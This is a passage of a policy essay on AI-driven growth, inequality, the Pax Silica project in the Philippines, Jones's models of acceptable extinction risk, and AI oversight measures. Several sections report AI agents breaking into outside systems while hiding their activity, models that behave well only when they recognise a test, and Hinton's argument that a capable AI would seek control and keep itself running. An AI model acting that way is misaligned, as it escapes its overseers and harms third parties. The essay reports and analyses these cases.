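The second row comes from the research firm TrendForce, and the next two from Epoch AI and Synergy Research Group. The last is an estimate by Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. Nvidia's share is higher when measured by sales, because Google and Amazon design many of their own chips and mostly keep them for their own data centres.

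Barr describes one scenario in which concentration increases because large developers have more data and computing power. These let them build better models, which then help them develop the next ones. In another scenario, AI is cheap for everyone.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, argued in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that talk of growth and national competition helps a few companies get public support with few conditions. Some evidence supports this. Virginia gave up $928 million in tax on data-centre equipment in the 2023 financial year, according to the state legislature's auditors, who also found that a typical data centre employs about 50 people once it is running. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to make federal land available for data centres, and the Department of Energy offered four of its sites.

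That shows where public resources are going, but not that the public gets a bad deal. The same auditors estimated that the industry supports 74,000 jobs in Virginia and adds about $9 billion a year to the state's GDP, mostly through construction. A fair contract would reflect both facts, for example by tying the tax break to jobs that last after construction ends.

Defenders of the industry reply that competition passes the gains on to customers, and the historical record supports them. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since the Second World War, and that nearly all the rest went to consumers. Stanford's AI Index reports that the price of using a model as good as the original ChatGPT fell about 280-fold in under two years. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also hold prices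 down, because a company that charges too much will lose customers to a free alternative.

The reply is right about models, but not about the whole supply chain. A hospital that downloads a free model still needs chips to run it, and probably rents them from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Competition between developers can even make chip makers richer by increasing the use of models.

Competition also determines only how AI companies and their customers divide the gains, and many of those customers are employers. If an insurer uses cheap AI to halve its claims department, the gain goes to the insurer's owners, or to policyholders if insurers compete hard. The former claims staff gain only a slightly cheaper policy. Barr similarly says that competition alone would not reduce inequality.

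### Between countries

In April 2025, IMF economists estimated that AI could raise growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Rich countries have more office work for AI to speed up, better infrastructure, and easier access to chips and data. The economists found that poorer countries would narrow the gap by preparing for AI, but probably not close it.

That December, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) warned of a "next great divergence", in which AI could reverse decades of poor countries catching up with rich ones. The White House uses nearly the same phrase for a race it intends to win. The UNDP still expected large gains from AI, including nearly $1 trillion for ASEAN economies over ten years, so a country can gain a lot while falling further behind richer ones.

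Cheap AI could also help most where experts are scarce. World Bank researchers estimated that secondary-school pupils in a Nigerian trial learned as much in six weeks of after-school sessions with an AI tutor as they normally would in well over a year. Such sessions need electricity and working computers, which many schools don't have.

Countries that supply land, power or minerals have less certain prospects. Malaysia has benefited from a similar position. Intel opened an assembly plant in Penang in 1972, local suppliers grew up around it, and the country now does about 13% of the world's chip testing and packaging. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020 to force companies to refine it there. Its nickel exports rose roughly tenfold in value, but Chinese companies control about three quarters of the refining, so much of the profit goes abroad, as in the invented country.

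### Pax Silica in the Philippines

The Philippines, which has large nickel reserves and a chip industry that mostly does assembly, testing and packaging, joined the American-led supply-chain partnership Pax Silica in April 2026. The partnership's first industrial hub would cover 4,000 acres at New Clark City, north of Manila. *Trump's Philippines Visit Sparks Protests Over US-led Pax Silica Project* (Le, 2026) describes what each side expects from the project.

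The government expects up to $70 billion of investment and up to 200,000 jobs. Joshua Bingcang, the outgoing head of the state agency in charge, wants the country to move beyond the low end of the chip business. That aim is sensible, and Penang shows it can work.

The hub is supposed to create one job for every $350,000 invested. That depends on factories, because data centres alone would employ far fewer people. The promised jobs also need to be weighed against AI's effects on the rest of the economy. About 1.9 million Filipinos work in call centres and other outsourced office jobs, which are among the jobs most exposed to AI. If that industry shrank by 11%, the country would lose more jobs than the hub is supposed to create.

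The hub's demands for water and electricity are easier to identify than its gains. At full size it would use 65 to 90 million litres of water a day, as much as 600,000 households. It would also use up to 3 gigawatts of electricity, about a fifth of the 2024 peak demand on Luzon, the country's main island. So far the agency has awarded a contract for 500 megawatts of solar power. Bingcang says the hub will use treated surplus water. Cathleen De Guzman, an organiser of the opposition, asked how the government could find water and power for the project when many Filipino families lack both.

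Land is the most bitter issue. Bingcang says that the site is public land, that foreign investors can only lease it, and that no indigenous people will have to move. Members of the Aeta, an indigenous people who live in the area, say the agency is already pressing them to leave. Le saw a letter to one resident stating that the project would affect the land they occupy. The Aeta's application for legal recognition of their ancestral land is still pending. If the government is confident that nobody will have to move, it could settle the application before building starts.

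The opposition began well before Trump's visit. Protesters marched through monsoon rain in August (Marquez 2026, *Rain or shine, No to Pax Silica*), and by early September indigenous communities and campaigners had formed a network against Pax Silica (Rodriguez 2026, *Indigenous communities, advocates launch network opposing Pax Silica*). On 15 November, two days before Trump spoke to ASEAN leaders about growth, police reportedly arrested more than 300 people (Giella 2026, *Why Donald Trump's AI Pax Silica Project Prompted Protests in Philippines*). Some marchers were also protesting against the war in Iran. On the southern island of Mindanao, opponents fear that the initiative will only exploit the country's natural resources (Rosete 2026, *Mindanao folk add their voices vs Pax Silica*).

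Filipinos will gain from the hub through wages, rent, taxes and orders for local suppliers. The government's headline figures cover only investment and jobs. Much of the $70 billion investment would pay for imported equipment, and any tax holidays for investors would reduce what the treasury receives. The lease and tax terms would therefore be a better guide to who benefits than the investment total.

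### What could spread the gains

Higher taxes on capital are the most direct remedy, but the growth strategies of the United States, Canada and Britain don't appear to include them. All three countries let firms deduct the cost of much new equipment immediately. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that American labour bore an effective tax rate of at least 25%, compared with about 5% for equipment and software. At these rates, a firm can save money by replacing a worker with a machine that is slightly worse at the job.

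The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Federal Reserve chair, Kevin Warsh, expect growth from AI to ease worries about the $40 trillion national debt, according to The News International's *US turns to AI productivity as worker income share hits record low* (2026). But growth would help less with the debt if it came as profit rather than wages, because the government would collect less tax on it. An extra dollar of wages typically brings in about 15 cents of payroll tax and 12 or 22 cents of income tax, while a dollar of corporate profit brings in at most 21 cents before shareholders pay tax on dividends.

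Some proposals would tax computing instead, for instance by taking a few percent of what AI companies charge. The tax would be easy to collect because so few companies run large data centres. But it would raise the price of AI for users such as rural clinics, so a tax on profits is better targeted unless companies can move those profits abroad.

Under public ownership, people get a share of the profits without having to wait for wages to rise. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2021 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed that large American companies give shares worth 2.5% of their value each year to a fund for all adults. Britain has a small fund that invests in domestic AI companies, but it pays no dividend to citizens. The American government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in 2025, mainly for national security.

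Many governments prefer sovereign compute, meaning data centres under national control. Canada, Britain, India and the European Union have programmes, and India rents chips to start-ups and researchers at subsidised prices. These programmes can protect a country from being cut off by a foreign supplier, and they help firms that couldn't afford the chips themselves. But they do little to change how income is distributed at home, and most of the money still goes to Nvidia.

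Nearly every strategy includes retraining. America's Action Plan recommends money for rapid retraining, and Canada and Britain promise training and help with new skills. China's "AI Plus" document also asks officials to assess risks to employment and steer innovation towards fields that create jobs, which is more than most governments do. Retraining can work. In American trials of programmes that prepared people for specific industries with employers' help, participants earned 14 to 39% more in the following year. General training courses have a much weaker record.

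But retraining helps only if employers are hiring. Most of the young people in the payroll data have just finished their education and need a first job. Canada's 90,000 jobs and placements for young people address that need more directly than another course would, provided employers keep some of the participants on afterwards.

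## Weigh the growth against the risks

The growth estimates, from Acemoglu's fraction of a percent to Hanson's 45% a year, all assume that AI does what its owners want, and none is lowered to account for the chance that it doesn't. This omission matters a great deal for superintelligence, because nobody has shown how people would keep control of a system that outthinks them. It hardly matters for something like a hospital's scheduling software, since people can switch it off and the damage is limited.

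With p as the chance of losing control, the full sum is:

expected gain = (1 − p) × gain if AI stays under control − p × loss if it doesn't

A government that makes a growth claim states the gain and treats the probability of disaster as zero. Critics object that for superintelligence this probability is above zero, that nobody knows how far above, and that it probably rises with the size of the gain. Someone can believe the promised growth would come and still think the risk is too great to take.

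The link between p and the gain is clearest in the research loop, one of the two routes to explosive growth. Growth speeds up in that loop only if AI does all the research, since people would slow it down. But those people also check the work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that OpenAI and Anthropic plan to reach superintelligence by automating their own research, and he guessed there was a 50% chance of such automation by the end of 2028. He said people would then resemble the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, relying on the AIs to explain what was going on (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

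### Who makes the objection

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably". More than 71,000 people have signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Its preamble makes a growth claim of its own, that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity". The organisers object to building superintelligence rather than to growth, and they think tools could bring much of the benefit without it.

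The two conditions are about as vague as Trump's sentence in Manila. The signatories don't say what share of scientists makes a consensus or who would count them, so a critic can fairly suspect that the ban would never end. Public buy-in is easier to measure, and it is far off. In the institute's own polling, 64% agreed with the call for a ban and 5% supported the status quo.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is more guarded. Bengio's group concluded that current systems lack the abilities they would need to escape human control, but are improving at some of them, such as working alone for long periods. Experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. The group also found that models have become better at telling a test from real use. That undermines the main way of showing that p is small,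 because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, took the objection to a private Senate briefing on 16 September. Senator Bernie Sanders had convened it, and the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra were also due to speak, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026). Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures.

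Hinton gave his reasons in an interview the following week, summarised in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026). In his example, somebody tells an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people. A very intelligent one would realise that nobody meant that, but it might still take control, because control helps with almost any task. It would also have a reason to keep itself running until the task was done. Hinton said of today's systems that "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them".

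He pointed to a real case from July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Researchers had told the agents to work out how to exploit a software flaw, and the agents learned to cooperate and hid what they were doing. In September OpenAI disclosed further hacks, some of which happened after it had added safeguards. The case shows that a developer can lose control of its systems for a while and that the systems can deceive it, but not that more capable systems would want to remove anybody.

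Hinton signed the Statement, but in the interview he asked for a milder measure, independent testing before release. He compared regulation to a car's steering wheel, not its brakes, and expects immense benefits in medicine.

In a speech on 1 December, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). He and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

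The bill's weak point is its definition of superintelligence. It covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. If a court agreed, the ban would also eliminate some of the ordinary gains that Canada and Britain are counting on, and its supporters would have to count that loss against it.

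Sanders argued that the authorities would shut down a restaurant that made its customers ill. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because superintelligence doesn't exist yet and so hasn't harmed anyone. A closer comparison, which Hinton said had impressed the senators, is drug approval, because a company has to show that a drug is safe before selling it.

### Safe because they are weak

Better evidence on current systems comes from a dispute over a 186-page risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the report, which covers misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low as of July.

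METR, the research group behind the trials with experienced programmers, published its review of that judgment in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

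The promised growth from superintelligence depends on very large gains in capability. If today's models are safe because they are weak, every gain makes them less safe. Safeguards may improve in the meantime, but somebody has to show that they are improving faster than the models, and METR's review gives little reason to assume that they are.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

Charles Jones, whose bottleneck model limits how fast AI can raise output, has also worked out how large a chance of extinction a society should accept in return for growth. In the first model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, society should keep using a dangerous AI as long as:

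yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

The value of a year of life is a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. American policymakers' usual figures imply about $250,000 for a year of life, and the average American consumes about $40,000, so the multiple is roughly 6. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year. If it carries a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone, another year costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption and brings 10%, so society should carry on. At a 2% risk the cost is 12%, and society should never start. (Jones calls the two risk levels "completely made up". He chose them to show how sharply the answer can flip.)

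Even a society that starts should stop at some point, because life becomes more valuable as people get richer. When to stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much as before when γ is 1, a quarter when γ is 2, and an eighth when γ is 3.

The result depends heavily on whether γ is 1 or 2. With a yearly extinction risk of 1% and γ at 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a total extinction risk of one in three. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk.

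In his second model, Jones treats the danger as a single gamble in which humanity switches the AI on and either everyone dies at once or growth is faster for ever. He then calculates the highest risk worth taking. When γ is above 1, well-being has an upper limit, however much people consume. With γ at 2, his figures put the average American at 6 on a scale that ends at 7, so even infinite consumption would add only one point. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver half of that point anyway, after discounting the future. The remaining half point out of seven would justify a risk of at most one in fourteen, or 7.1%.

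The table gives his cut-off values, except in the first column of results. That column applies his formula to growth of 2.6%, the rate that Canada's promise of 3% of GDP implies, on the generous assumption that the faster growth never ends.

| γ | Growth of 2.6% | Growth of 10% | Infinite consumption | Growth of 10%, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
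| 1.01 | 4.0% | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Jones prefers the lower rows because a γ of 1 or below would make any risk short of certain extinction worth taking for infinite consumption, a result he finds unappealing. Much of economics also assumes a γ above 1.

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 AI researchers about the risk that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. If γ is 2 or 3, growth of 10% a year would not justify either risk, and the growth in government strategies would fall far short. If γ is 2, infinite consumption would justify a 5% risk but not a 10% risk. Only the cut-offs in the last two columns are high enough to allow a 10% risk.

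### Why longer lives change the answer

In those columns, AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. There is a ceiling on how much extra wealth can improve a life, but it doesn't apply to extra years, so a second century is as good as the first. After discounting, halving the death rate raises the value of a person's remaining life by a third. Even if nobody got any richer, a person could accept a 25% chance of dying today in exchange and be no worse off on average. In the bottom rows, unlimited wealth raises that 25% by only a few percentage points.

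The best economic case for accepting a serious risk is that superintelligence could advance medicine and lengthen lives, but governments have hardly made it. None of their headline figures includes a gain in life expectancy, which GDP wouldn't measure anyway. Trump mentioned medicine in Manila, but nobody in his government has estimated how many years superintelligence would add to people's lives.

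The case also depends on the alternative. Jones compares a world with the dangerous AI to one that keeps its present death rate. The Statement's organisers seem to believe that specialised tools with no risk of extinction could design most of the same drugs. If they are right, the longer lives would appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out, and the cut-off would fall back towards the left of the table. Hinton's enthusiasm for AI in medicine is consistent with that view. How much of the medical progress needs superintelligence is one of the most important open questions here, and I know of no official estimate.

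Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk. If society discounts the future less, the cut-off for infinite consumption with γ at 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the cut-off rises to 91%, because all those future people would live longer too. Few voters would accept a 91% chance of extinction on those terms. Jones notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. The cut-offs would be lower for anyone who thinks extinction is worse.

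The model also implies that poorer people should accept more risk. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American would accept a yearly risk of 4% for growth of 10%, compared with 1.7% for the average American. A family in Manila could therefore reasonably want AI to be developed faster than a family in San Francisco would. But both families face the same risk, and most of the companies that decide how much of it to take are in or around San Francisco.

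### What reducing the risk is worth

Spending money and time might reduce the risk, so the choice isn't only between accepting and refusing it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of people. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person.

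How much to spend on reducing AI risk depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's main case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, half of that risk is avoidable, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations he ran with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in a third of them because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

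These results count only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future.

The 8.1% is not a budget proposal, because nobody has measured how well safety spending works and there aren't enough researchers to absorb that much money. But actual spending is so low that the model doesn't need to be very accurate to support higher spending. The £120 million that the British Treasury announced for the AI Security Institute in October is about 0.004% of a year's output, while 1% would be £31 billion. Most of the Covid "spending" was activity that people gave up, not money that a government paid out. By that measure, a company that holds back an AI model for six months of testing is also spending on safety.

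### What delay costs

About 60 million people die every year. If superintelligence would halve the death rate, each year of delay means about 30 million more deaths, and people who call for caution should say so openly.

Thirty million is just under 0.4% of the people alive. A year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points, even without counting people not yet born. Someone who thinks the risk is 10%, and that another year of safety work would bring it down to 9%, should wait, but someone who puts the whole risk at 0.1% should not. The lives lost to delay are a good argument against waiting only for people who think that the risk is small or that waiting wouldn't reduce it. The 30 million is an upper limit, because new drugs would still need years of trials.

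Lost income is easier to outweigh. If AI will eventually raise output by 3%, a year's delay costs 3% of one year's output, or about $2,550 for each American. At $10 million a life, the delay is worth that loss if it lowers each person's risk of death by one in 4,000. If AI would instead raise growth from 2% to 10%, a year's delay would leave people about 7% poorer in every later year. On Jones's valuation, avoiding that loss would justify accepting a risk of death of up to 1.2%.

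A later extension of his model, *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, examines when society should pause before using the technology. A correction in August 2025 reported an error in the code behind the results on pauses. The corrected results favour a pause in some cases where the original results did not.

### What the race argument supports

The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, rejected a moratorium in September "because then we will lose our edge to China", according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). He told the companies to slow themselves down if they wanted to. His argument about China is the strongest of the replies because it applies even if the risk is large. If a rival will build the same system anyway, a country that holds back loses the benefits and still faces the danger.

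Suppose, for illustration, that a rushed American project carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, a patient one 4%, and a rushed Chinese one 15%. Waiting then carries a 15% risk if China builds superintelligence first and a 4% risk if it doesn't, so waiting is safer unless China's chance of getting there first is above about 55%. If a rushed Chinese project were no more dangerous than a rushed American one, waiting would never increase the risk of catastrophe. The argument for rushing would then have to rest on the harm a hostile government could do with a superintelligence it controlled. That harm could be very great, but it concerns security rather than growth.

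The size of the American lead also matters, because a larger lead gives the country more time for testing before a rival catches up. At the United Nations, Trump claimed a large lead over China (Stan, *Trump tells the UN that AI is now ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner argues that the country can strengthen safety without losing the race (PBS News, *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety*, 2026).

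The race argument is a case for speed, but it doesn't show that superintelligence would drive growth, since the same case could be made for a weapon that added nothing to GDP. A country can also grow by using technology that was first built elsewhere, as Germany did with the steam engine. And if racing leads companies to test less, it becomes harder to meet the condition that the G20 ministers attached to their own growth claim, that deployment be "secure and reliable".

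### Incumbents and guesswork

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. AI companies may have the same motive. OpenAI and SpaceX have backed Anthropic's call to slow down frontier development, Ma reported, and a freeze would favor the companies that are ahead. Drug approval, the model that appealed to senators, can also reduce innovation. Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that a 1962 law requiring drug companies to prove that their products worked had cut the number of new drugs by more than half.

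Lawmakers can limit how much a rule protects incumbents by exempting small developers, as the European Union does by reserving its strictest duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. A ban on superintelligence would also affect the leading companies first, since they are trying to build it. Most importantly, protection for incumbents affects prices and profits and is a reason to write a rule carefully, but it has no bearing on whether people can control a superintelligence.

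A more serious problem is that experts are guessing at the odds, as Hinton himself says (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*). They have no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate how often humanity would survive it. Survey answers of 5% or 10% may reflect little more than a general unease, and confident predictions of disaster have failed before. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the following decade.

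But uncertainty about a risk doesn't make it zero. If one expert puts it at zero and another at 10%, a planner who trusts them equally should act on 5%. That is why optimal spending in Jones's simulations is high on average, even though it is zero in a third of them. The growth forecasts are also guesses, ranging from a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to more than 28 points, and governments still make growth claims despite that uncertainty. An official who dismisses the risk as speculative should apply the same standard to the benefits.

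### Naming a risk and costing it

Most government statements about this growth also mention risk. America's AI Action Plan says that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including cyberattacks and new weapons. The British Treasury says the economic gains depend on security, and Trump advised ASEAN leaders to be careful. None of these statements gives a probability for the risks or lowers the promised growth to account for them.

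Governments know how to weigh risks better than they do for AI. Britain's 2023 National Risk Register gave a pandemic a 5 to 25% chance within five years and rated its likely impact as catastrophic. Officials can compare those estimates with the cost of vaccines and hospital beds. The same register listed AI among long-term risks but gave no probability for it.

As a rough estimate, if a life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is an expected loss of $10,000 per American. A 3% rise in GDP adds about $2,550 per person a year, so it would take almost four years of that gain to offset the risk. A minister who thinks the chance is lower could publish that lower number, and the reasons for it, next to the growth figure.

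## Find out who answers for the promise and for the harm

Ministers should have to answer for growth promises that fail, while the company that built an AI model is the first to answer for damage the model does. Most governments have made it hard to hold either to account, because their growth targets are difficult to check and their agreements with developers carry no penalties.

### How to check a target

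To check a target, outsiders need a starting point, a date, a published measure and someone independent of ministers to report on progress.

| Promise | Starting point | Date | Measure | Who reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: 60% of firms use AI | 12% | 2034 | Business survey | Statistics Canada |
| Canada: 3% of GDP | No forecast without AI | Unclear | None for AI's share | Nobody measures it |
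| Britain: up to £47 billion a year | No forecast without AI | Ten years | None for AI's share | Nobody measures it |
| EU: 75% of firms use cloud, big data or AI | Yes | 2030 | Business surveys | European Commission, every year |
| Trump: greatest growth since the Industrial Revolution | None | None | None | Nobody |

The two adoption targets can be checked, but a firm can adopt AI and gain nothing from it. The GDP targets address the right outcome but are nearly impossible to check from GDP alone. Suppose forecasters expect Canada to grow by 2% a year without AI, which would take output from 100 to 110.4 in five years. The promised 3% gain would raise that to 113.7. But if growth without AI is only 1.4% a year, output with the full AI gain will reach 110.4, and the strategy will look as if it had done nothing. Forecasters often miss by that much over five years.

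Ministers could avoid this by publishing the assumptions behind the figure, such as how many firms will use AI, how much of their work they will use it for, and how much they will save. Auditors could then check each assumption, and would see a failure years before the deadline.

Canada's government previously promised that a programme of five "superclusters", one of them for AI in supply chains, would add C$50 billion to GDP and create 50,000 jobs over ten years. In 2020 the Parliamentary Budget Officer, who works for Parliament and not for ministers, concluded that the programme was unlikely to reach the GDP figure. That conclusion came early enough to be useful, and "AI for All" deserves an equally early independent assessment.

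The European Court of Auditors examined the EU's AI plans in 2024. The European Commission had met its target for research spending between 2018 and 2020, but Europe's investment gap with the United States still more than doubled over the same years. The auditors called the Commission's investment targets vague and outdated, and they found that it had no proper system for tracking results.

The British government mostly assesses its own progress. In January 2026 it counted 38 of the 50 recommendations in its AI Opportunities Action Plan as met. This count of actions includes no estimate of how much of the £47 billion has arrived. In March 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that 21 of the government's 72 riskiest old computer systems still had no money for repairs. This matters because the plan relies on the public sector to adopt AI.

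Stanford researchers led by Christie Lawrence checked 45 requirements that a law and two of Trump's first-term executive orders had placed on US federal agencies. In *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), they could confirm compliance with fewer than 40% of them from public records. Some agencies may have done the work without publishing it, but outsiders can't tell which ones did.

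### The accord of 29 September

The main American document on harm is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it with six company leaders, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Four are chief executives: Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Dario Amodei (Anthropic). The other two are OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, who signed for xAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder came to the lunch, according to *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), but neither is among the six.

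Most of the text appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company agrees to set up four layers of control:

1. Staff monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure that models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
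3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts.

The companies will also meet regularly to update their standards, and they accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

The clause about break-ins followed incidents at several AI companies. Mascellino noted that Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. Just before the meeting, OpenAI admitted that its agents had also accessed the websites of three federal agencies, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026).

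This is a sensible way to organise a company. Banks control risk in much the same way, but a bank also has a supervisor who can inspect the results and take away its licence. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of any consequence for a company that breaks it. Companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

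That last freedom undermines even the agreement's moral force, because a moral obligation works through shame, and people can't shame a company over an audit they haven't seen. The board committee may also be weak, because Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace directors who displease him.

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 of the companies on what they had publicly done to meet the commitments. The companies averaged just over half the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Most scored zero on protecting their models from theft. Voluntary commitments therefore had some effect, though the scores count only what companies disclosed.

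The accord might also have more legal force than intended. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and it has often done so over broken privacy promises. A company that told the public it had independent audits and then skipped them would risk a similar suit. But the FTC would have to choose to bring the case, and nobody has tried this with the accord.

Investors have better protection than the public, which has only the accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in a leaked prospectus for its planned share sale that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Once a prospectus is final, American shareholders can sue over false or missing statements in it, including statements about dangers like these.

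### The Super Intelligence Force

A month after asking the G20 to create no new bodies to oversee AI, Trump set up a body of his own. The Super Intelligence Force coordinates federal policy and the government's dealings with developers, consumer groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). Its four leaders are:

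- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence
- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office

They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

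*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Force has no statutory authority. It can't fine anyone or stop a release, although Ferguson's own agency can take companies to court. According to *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026), the Force has 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do, reportedly including how companies should report incidents. Its report is therefore due around the end of January 2027.

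Trump gave the Force two jobs, keeping America in the lead and protecting Americans' interests, which can conflict. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because critics thought it favored promotion over regulation.

Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Such a body could have a lot of power or very little. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA, a self-regulatory body for stockbrokers. FINRA has real power because most brokerages must by law belong to it and it can fine brokers or ban them from the business. A body that AI developers could leave whenever they liked would not have that power.

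### What Congress could require

Members of Congress have made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. The table compares them with the accord and the European Union's AI Act.

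| | Before release | If a model is dangerous or does damage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Company controls and an outside auditor | No penalty | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Government can block the model | Bill |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Government approval | Government can block the model | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside companies | Government can block the model; developers are liable to third parties for its unintended actions | Discussion draft |
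| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks | Fines and limits on sales | In force |

Schiff's bill comes closest to the drug-approval model that impressed senators in September. An official would have to sign off on a release, so it would be clear who answers for it. That official would also be cautious, because the public blames regulators far more for disasters they allowed than for benefits they delayed.

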